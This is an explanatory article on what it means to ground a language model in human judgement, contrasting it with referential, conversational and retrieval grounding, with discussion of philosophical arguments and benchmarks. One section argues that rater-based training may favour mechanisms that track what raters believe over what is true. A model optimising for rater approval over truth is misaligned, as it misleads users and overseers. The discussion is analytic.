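# Grounding language models in human judgement: what the term means and how it differs from retrieval and factual verification

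## What does it mean to ground a language model in human judgement?

Grounding a language model in human judgement means basing its behaviour, or the scoring of that behaviour, on recorded human judgements about what is acceptable or good. A language model is a program that produces text, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the study of language models, "grounding" has three other common meanings: the link between words and the things or perceptions they refer to, the work two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other, and the practice of giving a model documents and requiring it to base its answer on them. A model can be well grounded in one of these four senses and poorly grounded in another.

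### How a language model is made

Developers make a language model in stages. In the first, a training program works through a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then assigns a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that did come next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. After enough text, the model can continue almost any passage fluently, one token at a time.

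Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. People write sample answers to sample requests, called demonstrations, and the model trains on them by predicting text, as before. People also score or compare the model's answers, and further training makes answers like those people rated highly more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for this last step.

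A hypothetical example shows what the first stage leaves undecided. A frightened woman writes to a chatbot about her mother's cancer and asks what is going to happen. The chatbot retrieves a patient leaflet that gives the median survival time, meaning the time after diagnosis by which half of patients have died. Answer A opens with this figure. Answer B opens with a question about what she would like to know, followed by an offer to share the figure. Answer C contains the false claim that most patients recover.

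All three are plausible continuations of her message. Textbooks go straight to the figures, guides for nurses advise asking first, and online forums contain a lot of false comfort, so a model trained on all of them will give each kind of answer some probability. That probability depends on how writers continued similar passages, not on whether readers found those passages acceptable. A developer can instruct the model to be gentle and truthful, and may well get Answer B, but then the developer has made the choice by giving that instruction.

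*Technohybridism* (2026), a philosophical essay on how model output enters social life, discusses this point as an objection: models learn distributions of usage, and "distributions are not norms". The essay replies that text already bears traces of what people accept and reject, and that a model learns them, but it concedes that a generated sentence gains authority only when people take it up, evaluate it and correct it. That seems right, and it makes the gap between distributions and norms narrower than the quotation suggests. The probabilities of a model trained on many kind and honest answers partly reflect those answers, but prediction doesn't supply a reason to produce them rather than others.

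### A working definition

No standard definition of grounding in human judgement exists. The following one is a synthesis of what researchers ask for when they build and test such systems. A model, or a score given to a model, has this grounding when four conditions hold:

1. The judgement has a human source: particular people, or an identifiable group, made it.
2. Someone recorded the judgement in a form that others can use.
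3. A channel runs from the record to the model, so that the record changes what the model does or what score it receives.
4. Someone checks, on new cases and from time to time, that the model or the score still agrees with people.

The human source comes first because no one can train a model on "human judgement" in general. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, make this argument about "alignment", the usual word for getting AI systems to act as people want. Almost everyone can agree to alignment in the abstract, they write, but a team that hires annotators (people who label, rate or compare outputs) and writes guidelines for them has to decide which behaviours matter and whose reading of them counts. On choosing the people, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the data should represent the preferences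 of end users when those users need to agree with a model's decisions, as in detecting toxic language or picking out the main points of a meeting. They do not apply this rule to tasks with one correct answer, such as counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, where annotators disagree only because someone has miscounted.

The second and third conditions rule out a judgement that exists somewhere but has no effect. A code of medical ethics in the training text is treated like any other text there. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI together with the institutions that use it, makes the general point that a system can represent the content of human norms, in words or in formal notation, and still not be aligned with them. In the cancer case, the hospital's guidance on breaking bad news would have to be used in the training, the instructions or the scoring before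 it could count in favour of one answer over another.

Developers can most easily skip the fourth condition, because a system that passed once looks the same after it has drifted. The condition matters most where the channel includes a judge model, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 models as judges on 20 human-annotated datasets. The models' agreement with people varied a great deal with the property being judged, the expertise of the human judges and whether a person or a machine had written the text. The study concludes that researchers should validate a judge against human judgements before using it. Training can also change a judge without bringing it closer to people, which only a comparison with human judgements can reveal. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a small model on moral argument with itself as the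 source of reward, then compared its choices with crowdsourced ratings of argument quality. On the pairs that it could decide both before and after training, it picked the argument people had rated higher about 82% of the time, as often as before.

More machine scoring also cannot make up for too few human comparisons. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives this statistically. Its method uses a judge model's comparisons to estimate where a new model would fall on a scale built from past human comparisons. Adding machine comparisons does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the human scale itself, and for the scores it affects, only more human comparisons would reduce it.

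### A case that meets the definition and a case that fails it

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a language model that facilitates group discussions and learns from a judge model's verdicts. At each decision point, the facilitator either speaks or stays silent. The researchers sampled 50 of these points and recruited 20 annotators to vote on them. Each point received four votes, and an option counted as the human preference if at least three votes agreed on it. Using its first rubric, or list of scoring criteria, the judge agreed with the annotators at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the facilitator learned from that judge, it added a rule to its playbook to intervene every so many turns, which no annotator had endorsed. After the researchers rewrote the rubric, kappa rose to 0.70.

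All four conditions hold here. The annotators are the source, their votes are the record, the judge and its rubric are the channel into the facilitator's learning, and the kappa figure is the check. The check is modest because it covers only fifty points, and agreement on new points could be lower if the researchers rewrote the rubric with these in view. The annotators also disagreed among themselves. Two of them gave the same verdict 47% of the time, while the judge matched an individual vote 66% of the time. The paper therefore calls the judge a proxy for the median annotator and "not an oracle".

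Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, starts from a problem similar to that of Answers A and B, where two correct answers can differ in usefulness. Khan had five models answer 25 prompts and then rank all five anonymous answers to each, repeating this five times for a total of 3,125 evaluations. The average scores ranged from about 2.3 to 3.5 and changed little between runs. No person ranked the answers. The rubric the models followed (relevance, correctness, clarity and conciseness) might count as a limited record of human judgement, but the study still doesn't meet the fourth condition because Khan compared none of the rankings with a person's. Khan acknowledges this and presents the scores as preferences among models. Khan also notes that models with overlapping training data may share biases. Their steady agreement is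 therefore weak evidence of what people would prefer.

### The kinds of reference point

Reference points are the items that carry human judgement into training or scoring. Kirk and colleagues describe most of the following kinds in their survey of alignment datasets.

- A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate.
- A rewrite is a model's answer that a person has edited into a better one.
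- A comparison records which of two or more answers a person preferred.
- A rating places a single answer on a scale, for instance from 1 to 5 for helpfulness.
- Written feedback explains what is right or wrong with an answer.
- A written rule states what good answers do in general, and a set of such principles for training or assessing a model is called a constitution.
- A rubric lists criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an answer.
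- A past decision is a judgement that people made for some other purpose, such as an upvote on a forum.

Comparisons, written rules and upvotes differ in how much they reveal about human judgement. If an annotator prefers Answer A to Answer B, the comparison records the choice but not the reason. A rule such as "find out what the person wants to know before giving a prognosis" records the reason, but someone still has to decide whether a given answer satisfies it. Upvotes are the hardest to interpret. One dataset that Kirk and colleagues examined uses Reddit votes as a sign of helpfulness, although nobody had told the voters to judge helpfulness.

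Rubrics can capture the direction of a preference better than its strength. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test built on rubrics for individual users' preferences, a judge model picked the same answer as the human annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But the gap between its scores was smaller. The judge gave the better answers 0.86 on average and the worse ones 0.39, while people gave them 0.97 and 0.12.

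### Four uses of one word

| Sense of "grounding" | What it connects | What failure looks like | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential and sensorimotor | Words with things in the world, or with perception and movement | A robot knows "red" and "mug" but reaches for the wrong object when told to fetch the red mug | Try new combinations of familiar words; compare a model's associations with people's |
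| Conversational | One speaker's understanding with the other's | Both carry on with different ideas of what the request meant | Look for clarifying questions, confirmations and corrections in the dialogue |
| Retrieval | An answer with the documents supplied | The answer contains a claim that the documents do not support | Compare each claim with the documents |
| Human judgement | A model's behaviour, or its score, with recorded human judgements | People reject an answer that the model favours or the scoring rewards | Compare outputs or scores with people's judgements on new cases |

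Researchers in language processing used the first three senses before the current generation of chatbots appeared. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, searched S2ORC, a large collection of academic papers, for work from 1980 to 2020 that used terms for grounding in the title or abstract. They recorded details of each paper, including the task, the kind of data, the technique and whether it covered more than one language. They note that the sample was not exhaustive, because work on grounding doesn't always use the word. In the papers they found, "grounding" meant almost any linking of text to data or to something other than text, most often images, but also video, speech, databases and, more rarely, colours or brain signals. Few papers dealt with several languages, and datasets for interactive settings had not grown as image datasets had.

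Cognitive scientists used the word more narrowly, for the process by which two people establish the shared information they need to communicate. Chandu and colleagues drew on this difference to distinguish static from dynamic grounding. In static grounding, the system takes its data as correct. When someone asks about the weather, it looks up the answer in a database, and the only test is whether it finds the right entry. In dynamic grounding, the parties have to build their common ground first. A robot told to put the dragon fruit on the rack may need to ask what a dragon fruit is or which of two racks the speaker means, and to keep asking until the request is clear. Most of the research Chandu and colleagues surveyed dealt with static grounding. In the cancer case, Answer A uses the leaflet as the only common ground, while Answer B starts with a question.

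The survey describes human feedback as one route to dynamic grounding. One example is a 2020 OpenAI project that used people's choices between summaries to train a model to summarise text. This was an early instance of grounding in human judgement by the definition above. Chandu and colleagues preferred feedback in natural language to scores because it is closer to how people reach an understanding. They also warned that common ground is culturally specific, and said that people who build new tasks should state whom the tasks serve.

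Software companies have since settled on the document sense of grounding. Google Cloud's *Grounding API* defines grounding as the ability to connect a model's output to "verifiable sources of information", and all the types of grounding Google Cloud offers use data sources, such as web search, maps and a customer's own files. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* compares an answer with source material the customer provides, though its wording doesn't clearly separate unsupported claims from untrue ones. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes separate scores for grounding and relevance, so "The capital of UK is London" can pass on grounding but fail on relevance if the question was about Japan. None of these checks includes a score for whether the answer was considerate.

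Researchers in 2025 and 2026 use the word in all four senses. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) concerns the link between language and lived experience, and reports that even the best models remain far from people in how they connect abstract concepts to that experience. In *Generation Space Size* (2025), "grounding actions" are conversational moves such as asking for clarification or correcting a misunderstanding. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes instructions for a "factual grounding assessment tool" whose actual task is to rate whether an answer can be traced to the evidence supplied.

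Some philosophical work includes norms in the theory of meaning. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes grounding through the senses, through reliable information about the world, and through taking part in a community's practice of giving reasons. In *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2025) propose testing any claim that a system is grounded against a standard declared in advance. They point out that a system may pass the test for reference to objects and fail the one for social use. The working definition above demands less than the third kind of grounding, because a model can meet it without giving or understanding reasons, as long as its outputs or scores are held to the judgements of people who do.

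One system can also combine two senses of grounding. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for unsupported statements by models that process sound, uses a judge model to decide whether an answer stays within the evidence. Giving the judge a rubric for each question improved its agreement with human annotators the most. Examples labelled by the annotators helped further, while web search changed little. Human judgement therefore partly determined which statements counted as supported.

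The phrase "grounded in human judgement" is used mainly about evaluation. Khan describes human ratings as a "grounding mechanism" for machine scoring, and Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, advertises rankings "grounded in real human judgement at population scale" on its *Leaderboards* page. One of these rankings covers 27 models, uses the judgements of more than 20,000 people and breaks the results down by 22 demographic groups. As the company describes it, a model's place in that ranking depends directly on what people preferred. The ranking does not change the models unless a developer trains on the results.

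## How does it differ from linking words to the world?

Linking words to the world determines what an answer is about, but not whether people find it acceptable, which depends on grounding in human judgement. In the cancer case, Answers A and C are both about real patients and how their illness progresses, so A can be true and C false. A model could link every word to the right thing and still open with the median survival time, which people may find unacceptable.

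Some philosophers argue that training on people's ratings can create the connection between a model's words and the world. If they are right, one kind of training can produce both kinds of grounding, though each still has its own test.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated what he called the symbol grounding problem with a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner could memorise every entry without finding out that one of them means "horse". Harnad thought the AI programs of the time were in this position, because they handled symbols purely by their shape. Any meaning in their output came from the people who read it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) calls this extrinsic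 meaning, as opposed to intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on an outside interpreter.

Language models represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the vectors so that tokens used in similar contexts end up close together. The vector for "tumour" is therefore less arbitrary than a symbol in an early AI program, but its closeness to the vector for "cancer" is still a relation between two lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how either list could be about a tumour, and call this the vector grounding problem.

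Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, although it knows no English and has never seen the things they write about. It then cuts the cable and answers both of them. Its replies may read well, but it doesn't know that the word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

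Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be found out when someone asked about something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story assuming that the castaways might never find out. No performance, however good, could then count as a counterexample, so the story rests on the intuition that replies produced from statistics alone have no meaning of their own.

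### Five notions of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers have called grounding when they discuss meaning:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation with the thing it represents. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect with the city.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word with perception and movement, as "football" connects with the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
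- **Relational grounding** connects words with other words. People learn "bachelor" partly by accepting that bachelors are unmarried men.
- **Communicative grounding** is their name for conversational grounding.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects words with a store of knowledge. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, searched a set of medical rules to diagnose blood infections, and systems that retrieve documents do something comparable.

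The conversational notion of grounding comes from Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who described it in 1991. A remark joins the speakers' common ground only once they have established that the listener understood it. If the remark was garbled or ambiguous, the listener may ask the speaker to rephrase it. Linguists call such corrections and clarifications repair. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, cites a study across several languages that found an attempt at repair about every 1.4 minutes.

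People often use conversational grounding to work out what their words refer to. For example, a doctor might use "survive" to mean being alive five years later, while a patient's daughter takes it to mean being cured. They can only discover the difference by talking.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations with other representations. Linking the word "football" to a mental image of a football doesn't explain what connects the image to the ball. In the 2023 version of their paper, they imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link its word for football to sights, sounds and movements in great detail. But it would still have learned only from recordings,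 just as a language model learns only from text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rule out the other three for similar reasons. Many different networks of words could each be internally consistent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits the world. Speakers who reach an understanding use words that already mean something, and database entries are also made of such words. They make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

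None of the five notions concerns whether people find an utterance acceptable. Conversational grounding comes closest because it depends on the other person's response, but it succeeds once that person has understood. The woman who receives Answer A may understand the survival figure and still wish the chatbot had asked her first. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that representations are subject to a standard of correctness, which they call descriptive normativity. Answer C fails that standard because it is false, but Answer A meets it no matter how badly the woman takes it.

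### How human feedback could supply reference

They use human feedback to explain how a model trained on text could refer to anything. They start from theories in the philosophy of mind that try to explain meaning without presupposing it. On these theories, an internal state represents something when it meets one requirement about information and another about function.

The information requirement is that the state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and that the system uses this information. The function requirement is that evolution or learning selected the state because it carries the information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When people look at the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which they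 see the outline of a triangle that isn't drawn, these neurons respond to edges that are not there. They misrepresent because they fail at their function. Smoke without fire doesn't misrepresent anything, because smoke doesn't have the function of carrying information about fire.

The argument about RLHF then runs as follows:

1. Text carries information about the world through the people who wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned of it from others. A model trained on text is one more link in the chain.
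2. Predicting the next token sets a standard inside language only. If a training text contains the false claim that most patients recover, the training program rewards the model for giving "recover" a high probability, whatever happens to patients.
3. Raters who reward truthfulness set a standard that depends on the world. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges rank answers solely by how much truth and falsehood they contain, and training makes the more accurate answers more probable.
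4. Training therefore favours internal states that help to produce accurate answers. A state that helps because it carries information about survival rates gains the function of carrying it.
5. A state with this function can fail at it. If it leads the model to produce Answer C, the model has misrepresented survival rates as well as displeased the raters.

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that such states and outputs have meaning of their own, and leave open whether a model understands anything or has a mind. They also argue in their 2025 revision that prediction alone may supply reference in limited domains. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can come to encode the position on the board, because doing so helps it predict the next move. The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the requirements of information and function,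 along with the conclusion that language models can meet both. In a later post on the Brains Blog, a philosophy site, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward and present the argument from prediction more tentatively.

### Do raters reward truth or the appearance of truth?

The third step depends on the raters, who reward answers that look true to them and can be wrong. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, one true and one false, and choose the true answer in 950. In the other 50, a shared mistaken belief leads them to choose the false one. A mechanism in the model that tracks the facts would match their choices 950 times, while one that tracks their beliefs would match all 1,000. Other things being equal, training favours the second mechanism. By the function requirement, that mechanism's function is then to carry information about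 what raters believe.

The judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example rank by truth alone, so the problem does not arise. For real raters, the theory offers a partial defence, since it requires representations only to be accurate enough, enough of the time. If a rater looks up the survival figure and rewards the correct answer, the answer succeeds because it matches the figure. The argument is therefore stronger when raters check facts than when they go by impression.

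Even where the objection succeeds, the model's states still refer to something. Raters' beliefs are part of the world, so a state selected for tracking those beliefs would be about them. Such a model would be closely tied to human judgement and less securely tied to tumours. Something similar happens when raters reward tact. Answer B is more considerate than Answer A because of how people in the woman's position take such news, not because of any fact about tumours, so training on tact would select for states that track those reactions.

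Harnad rejected the RLHF argument for a different reason in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings. He was commenting on the abstract and had only skimmed the paper. He agrees that most words get their grounding indirectly, through other words, but says that some must get it directly, as "apple" does for someone who can recognise and handle apples. He cites his earlier work on dictionaries, which found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the rest. Blind people can learn about colour from what others tell them because they already have enough direct experience to understand the words. A text-only model has no such experience, and ratings do not provide it. Harnad thinks a robot that learned to recognise and handle things for itself would have a chance of grounding its words.

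This is partly a disagreement about what sensorimotor grounding is. Coelho Mollo and Millière set it aside because they take it to link one representation to another. Harnad means an ability to deal with the apple itself, so their objection doesn't quite apply to his view. But an ability to pick out apples doesn't by itself explain why the state behind it is about apples rather than red, round shapes, though a history of selection might. The two sides may be closer on some recent robots. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out models trained on images, language and robot movements together, since training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help actions succeed.

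Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant one of the five notions but denies that RLHF supplies it. Cojocariu argues that selection-based theories of meaning became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Language models are selected for producing adequate language, so their selection history connects them to the world only through human raters.

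Coelho Mollo and Millière have a reply to part of Cojocariu's objection. People also depend on others for what they know about uranium, yet they still refer to it. But people have many other connections to the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on human mediation is a substantial difference from the biological case. The uranium example shows that a connection through other people can be enough for some words, but not that all of a system's connections could be of this kind. Cojocariu's objection therefore remains serious.

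Grounding in human judgement is meant to hold a model to other people's judgements, so a borrowed standard is not a defect. Cojocariu also concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real referential grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. Researchers can test agreement with human judgement without settling that question. A word filter on a children's website could meet all four conditions of the working definition, even if the words meant nothing to the filter, provided that parents chose the words and someone kept checking that the parents still agreed with what it blocked. A link to the world can also exist without grounding in human judgement, since neurons that detect edges represent edges without anyone judging whether the result is acceptable.

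### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

Schlangen, a computational linguist, holds a rival view of what grounds language. He starts from a test, which he calls profoundly unfair, of a version of GPT-3, a language model that could take only typed text. In May 2022 the model fluently described the colour green, but when a user held two objects up to the screen and asked which was green, it repeated the description. The usual remedy was to train models on images as well. Schlangen argues that this would miss something, because the connections between words and the world are norms. Someone who sees a tiger *ought* to believe that there is a tiger, and therefore that there is an animal, and ought to say "there is a tiger" to inform an English speaker of it. A speaker who says this takes on a commitment, and others can object if the animal turns out to be a large cat.

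On this view, language is grounded in the community of people who use it. Schlangen distinguishes two ways of relating to that community's norms. Norm conformance is behaviour that agrees with a norm, as when a captioning program labels pictures of tigers correctly. Norm participation means treating norms as reasons that people can give, ask for and dispute. If someone calls a leopard a tiger, a friend can point out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, and the speaker can accept or contest the correction.

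Children learn to take part in this early. Schlangen cites a study of infants aged 12 to 18 months in which about half of their attempts to communicate led to repair. Adults occasionally go to court over what a word means. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes counted as vegetables for tax purposes, although botanically they are fruit.

Schlangen's view has much in common with grounding in human judgement because both find the standard in people. But his norms help determine what words mean as well as what it is acceptable to say, and he expects much more of the speaker. A model trained to give Answer B conforms to the norm of asking before giving a prognosis. Suppose the woman replies that she asked a plain question and wants a plain answer. To take part in the norm, the model would have to recognise that her reason removes the point of asking first, and give her the figure. If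 a relative demanded the figure on her behalf, the model might have to explain why the choice was hers.

In 2022 Schlangen judged that language-processing systems were capable only of conformance, because developers optimised them for accuracy. Chatbots now accept images, give reasons on request and often revise an answer when a user objects, so they no longer fail his colour test. It is harder to say whether they now take part in norms. A model can give reasons because training rewarded it for doing so, which would be conformance to a more demanding norm. Schlangen considered a similar objection, that a sufficiently accurate system would be indistinguishable from a participant. He answered that this assumes there is a single correct set of norms that a dataset could contain, which is unlikely for a category such as "weed".

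### Learning an unfamiliar norm

One way to get past what a model has absorbed in training is to give it a norm it cannot have met before, as *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. A model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café or a clothing shop, alongside other characters that follow scripts. The newcomer has its own errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has a hidden rule, one of 50 that are all deliberately arbitrary. The rule may forbid a certain door, require people to circulate in one direction, shape the queue into a zigzag or reserve seats for one group. Breaking it is always physically possible, but a red X then marks the offender for everyone to see.

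The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, and after each step it writes down what it believes the rule is. Li and colleagues then fix its final belief and test the newcomer in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the rule. It succeeds only if it finishes its errands without ever breaking the rule.

Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of tests on the layouts where it had learned the rule and 51.3% on new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0% on the familiar layouts. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so it had little trouble with the errands themselves. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in working out the rule. People reached 88%, but that figure takes the best performance on each of 25 rules rather than the average, so it mainly shows that the task is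 possible.

The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs improved less after they saw others break the rule and hardly at all after they saw others keep it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol held the belief that it must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups, even as other characters made 173 moves that would have violated such a rule but received no penalty. It revised this belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on a mixture of that and their own violations.

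Li and colleagues gave a small model extra training, both in choosing permitted actions and in judging other characters' actions. This raised its success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

These results partly support Schlangen's distinction. A model's drop from following a stated rule about 90% of the time to 44% when it has to infer the rule suggests that it conforms to a known norm more easily than it joins an unfamiliar practice. But NormGym doesn't test participation in his full sense, because the newcomer can only move in four directions or wait. It can't ask why the queue zigzags, object to the rule or correct another character. The rules are also arbitrary, so there would be little reason to offer for them. A model's score therefore doesn't show how well it can justify or discuss a norm.

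### Testing one system against several standards

Quigley and Maynard's audit framework can keep these questions apart because it requires an auditor to declare which of three kinds of meaning is being tested. Extensional meaning concerns things and conditions in the world, inferential meaning concerns what follows from what, and social-normative meaning concerns what an utterance commits or entitles people to do.

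The basic measurement compares the meaning a system gives an expression with the meaning the auditor intended. An encoder Φ turns an expression σ into an internal representation, and a readout *A* turns that representation into a meaning. The system's interpretation is therefore *g*(σ) = *A*(Φ(σ)). The auditor supplies the intended meaning *I*(σ) and a measure of distance *d*, and the error is

ε(σ) = *d*(*g*(σ), *I*(σ)).

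To pass on accuracy, the system must keep its overall error within a limit the auditor has declared. An audit of a different kind of meaning uses the same encoder, but the readout, the intended meaning and the measure of distance can all differ, so the verdict can differ too.

Suppose a chatbot opens its reply to the frightened woman with "half of patients die within 14 months". An extensional audit might set the error at 0 if the model interprets the sentence as the median survival time of the right patients, and at 1 otherwise. The model interprets it correctly, so it scores 0 and passes. For a social-normative audit, Quigley and Maynard suggest basing the error on the expected effort needed to repair the conversation. If the auditor allows one extra message for repair and the conversation typically needs four, the same sentence fails.

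These figures are invented, and Quigley and Maynard describe measurement of the social kind as less settled. In their own, much simpler example, an agent in a small grid world interpreted six individual words accurately, with a largest error of 0.098, but failed on a withheld combination of words. They acknowledge that agreement with a declared standard may show only that a system conforms to what the analyst assigned, so the standard itself needs justification.

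The framework also identifies evidence that the RLHF argument would need. Quigley and Maynard distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to a system's success now from whether training retained it because of that contribution. In the grid world and in a pilot study of word vectors, they found evidence that a mechanism was contributing but could not establish why training had retained it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's function requirement concerns why a mechanism was retained. One way to investigate this would be to train copies of a model with and without rewards for truthfulness, then see whether a mechanism that carries information about the facts persists only in the rewarded copies.

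## What do retrieval and factual checks establish?

Retrieval grounding can establish that an answer keeps to the documents supplied to the model, while factual verification can establish that the answer is true, as far as the available evidence shows. An answer can pass one check and fail the other. Both checks depend on human judgement because people choose the sources and decide what counts as support.

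### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model stores what it learns in training in its parameters, where facts are hard to update or trace to a source. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave a model a collection of text to search, a method they called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system achieved the best results then reported on three question-answering tasks, and its text was more specific, varied and factual than that of a leading model working from its parameters alone.

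*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes ordinary text generation as a function that turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *f*(*x*). Retrieval adds relevant outside knowledge to the input. For a hospital chatbot, the steps might be as follows:

1. A program cuts the hospital's leaflets into short passages and builds an index of them.
2. The user's question, sometimes after rewording, becomes a search query.
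3. The program ranks the passages by how well they match the query and selects the top few.
4. It places these passages in the prompt, the text the model receives, together with the question and some instructions.
5. The model writes an answer.
6. The model marks each claim with a citation to one of the passages.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a simple version of this method for an experiment on citations. For one set of 499 questions, they cut Wikipedia text into 40,791 passages of about 100 tokens each. They ranked the passages with BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rarer words more weight. They gave the model the top five passages, numbered, and instructed it to answer only from these passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know"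 if the passages did not contain the answer.

The search limits which sources the model can use. If the leaflet on survival ranks sixth, a chatbot that receives five passages can't use it. For 186 of the 499 questions, all five passages came from the same document, so the model had almost no choice of what to cite. The basic model in the experiment replied "I don't know" to 30% of the questions.

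### When does a source support a claim?

Hannah Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, tests whether an ordinary reader would agree that a statement is true "according to" its source. Suppose a leaflet gives a median survival time of 14 months. "Half of patients live for at least 14 months" would pass, but "Your mother has 14 months to live" would fail because the leaflet gives a figure for a group of patients, not for her. The test only checks a statement against its source, so even a doctor who knows the leaflet is out of date can agree that the median is 14 months according to the leaflet.

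A long answer often mixes supported and unsupported claims, so many checkers start by splitting it up. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of facts that the source supports. For example, "Chemotherapy is the usual first treatment and often causes tiredness" would become two facts, and the source might support only one of them. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, also splits the answer, but uses a language model to search the web for evidence on each fact.

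FActScore therefore measures whether a chosen source supports a model's claims, and it measures truth only to the extent that the source is accurate and complete. Searching the web adds sources, but someone still has to decide which to trust and what to do when they disagree.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,104 factual questions that models answer from memory. Three annotators checked each proposed answer on the web. They marked an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if sources disagreed. The last two rules can reject a true answer. They suit a benchmark that needs questions with one settled answer, but a fact-checker who applied them everywhere would mark true but obscure claims as false.

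A score based on the share of correct claims also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A chatbot that made one obviously true claim and stopped would score 100%.

### Five claims and two scores

An invented example shows how support and truth can differ within one answer. A hospital printed its leaflet several years ago, when the median survival time for a certain cancer was 14 months. A new drug has since raised it to 20. A chatbot that uses the leaflet makes five claims:

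| Claim | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemotherapy is the usual first treatment. | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Chemotherapy often causes tiredness. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Relatives can phone a specialist nurse. | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The median survival time is 14 months. | Yes | No |
| 5. Patients can ask for a second opinion. | No | Yes |

Four of the five claims are grounded and four are true, but only three pass both checks, because claim 4 is false and claim 5 is ungrounded.

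Raising one score can lower the other. If the developer makes the chatbot delete claim 5, groundedness rises to 4/4 but truth falls to 3/4. If the chatbot keeps all five claims but replaces 14 months with 20, a figure from its training data, truth rises to 5/5 but groundedness falls to 3/5. The best remedy is to correct the leaflet, but a groundedness score doesn't show that the leaflet is wrong. The same limit applies to what Chandu and colleagues call static grounding.

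### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, tests how well models keep to a document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,719 examples, 859 of them kept private to protect the test. Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it and an instruction to answer only from the document. People wrote the requests, which cover fields such as medicine, law and finance. Jacovi and colleagues excluded tasks that needed creative writing, expert knowledge or mathematics.

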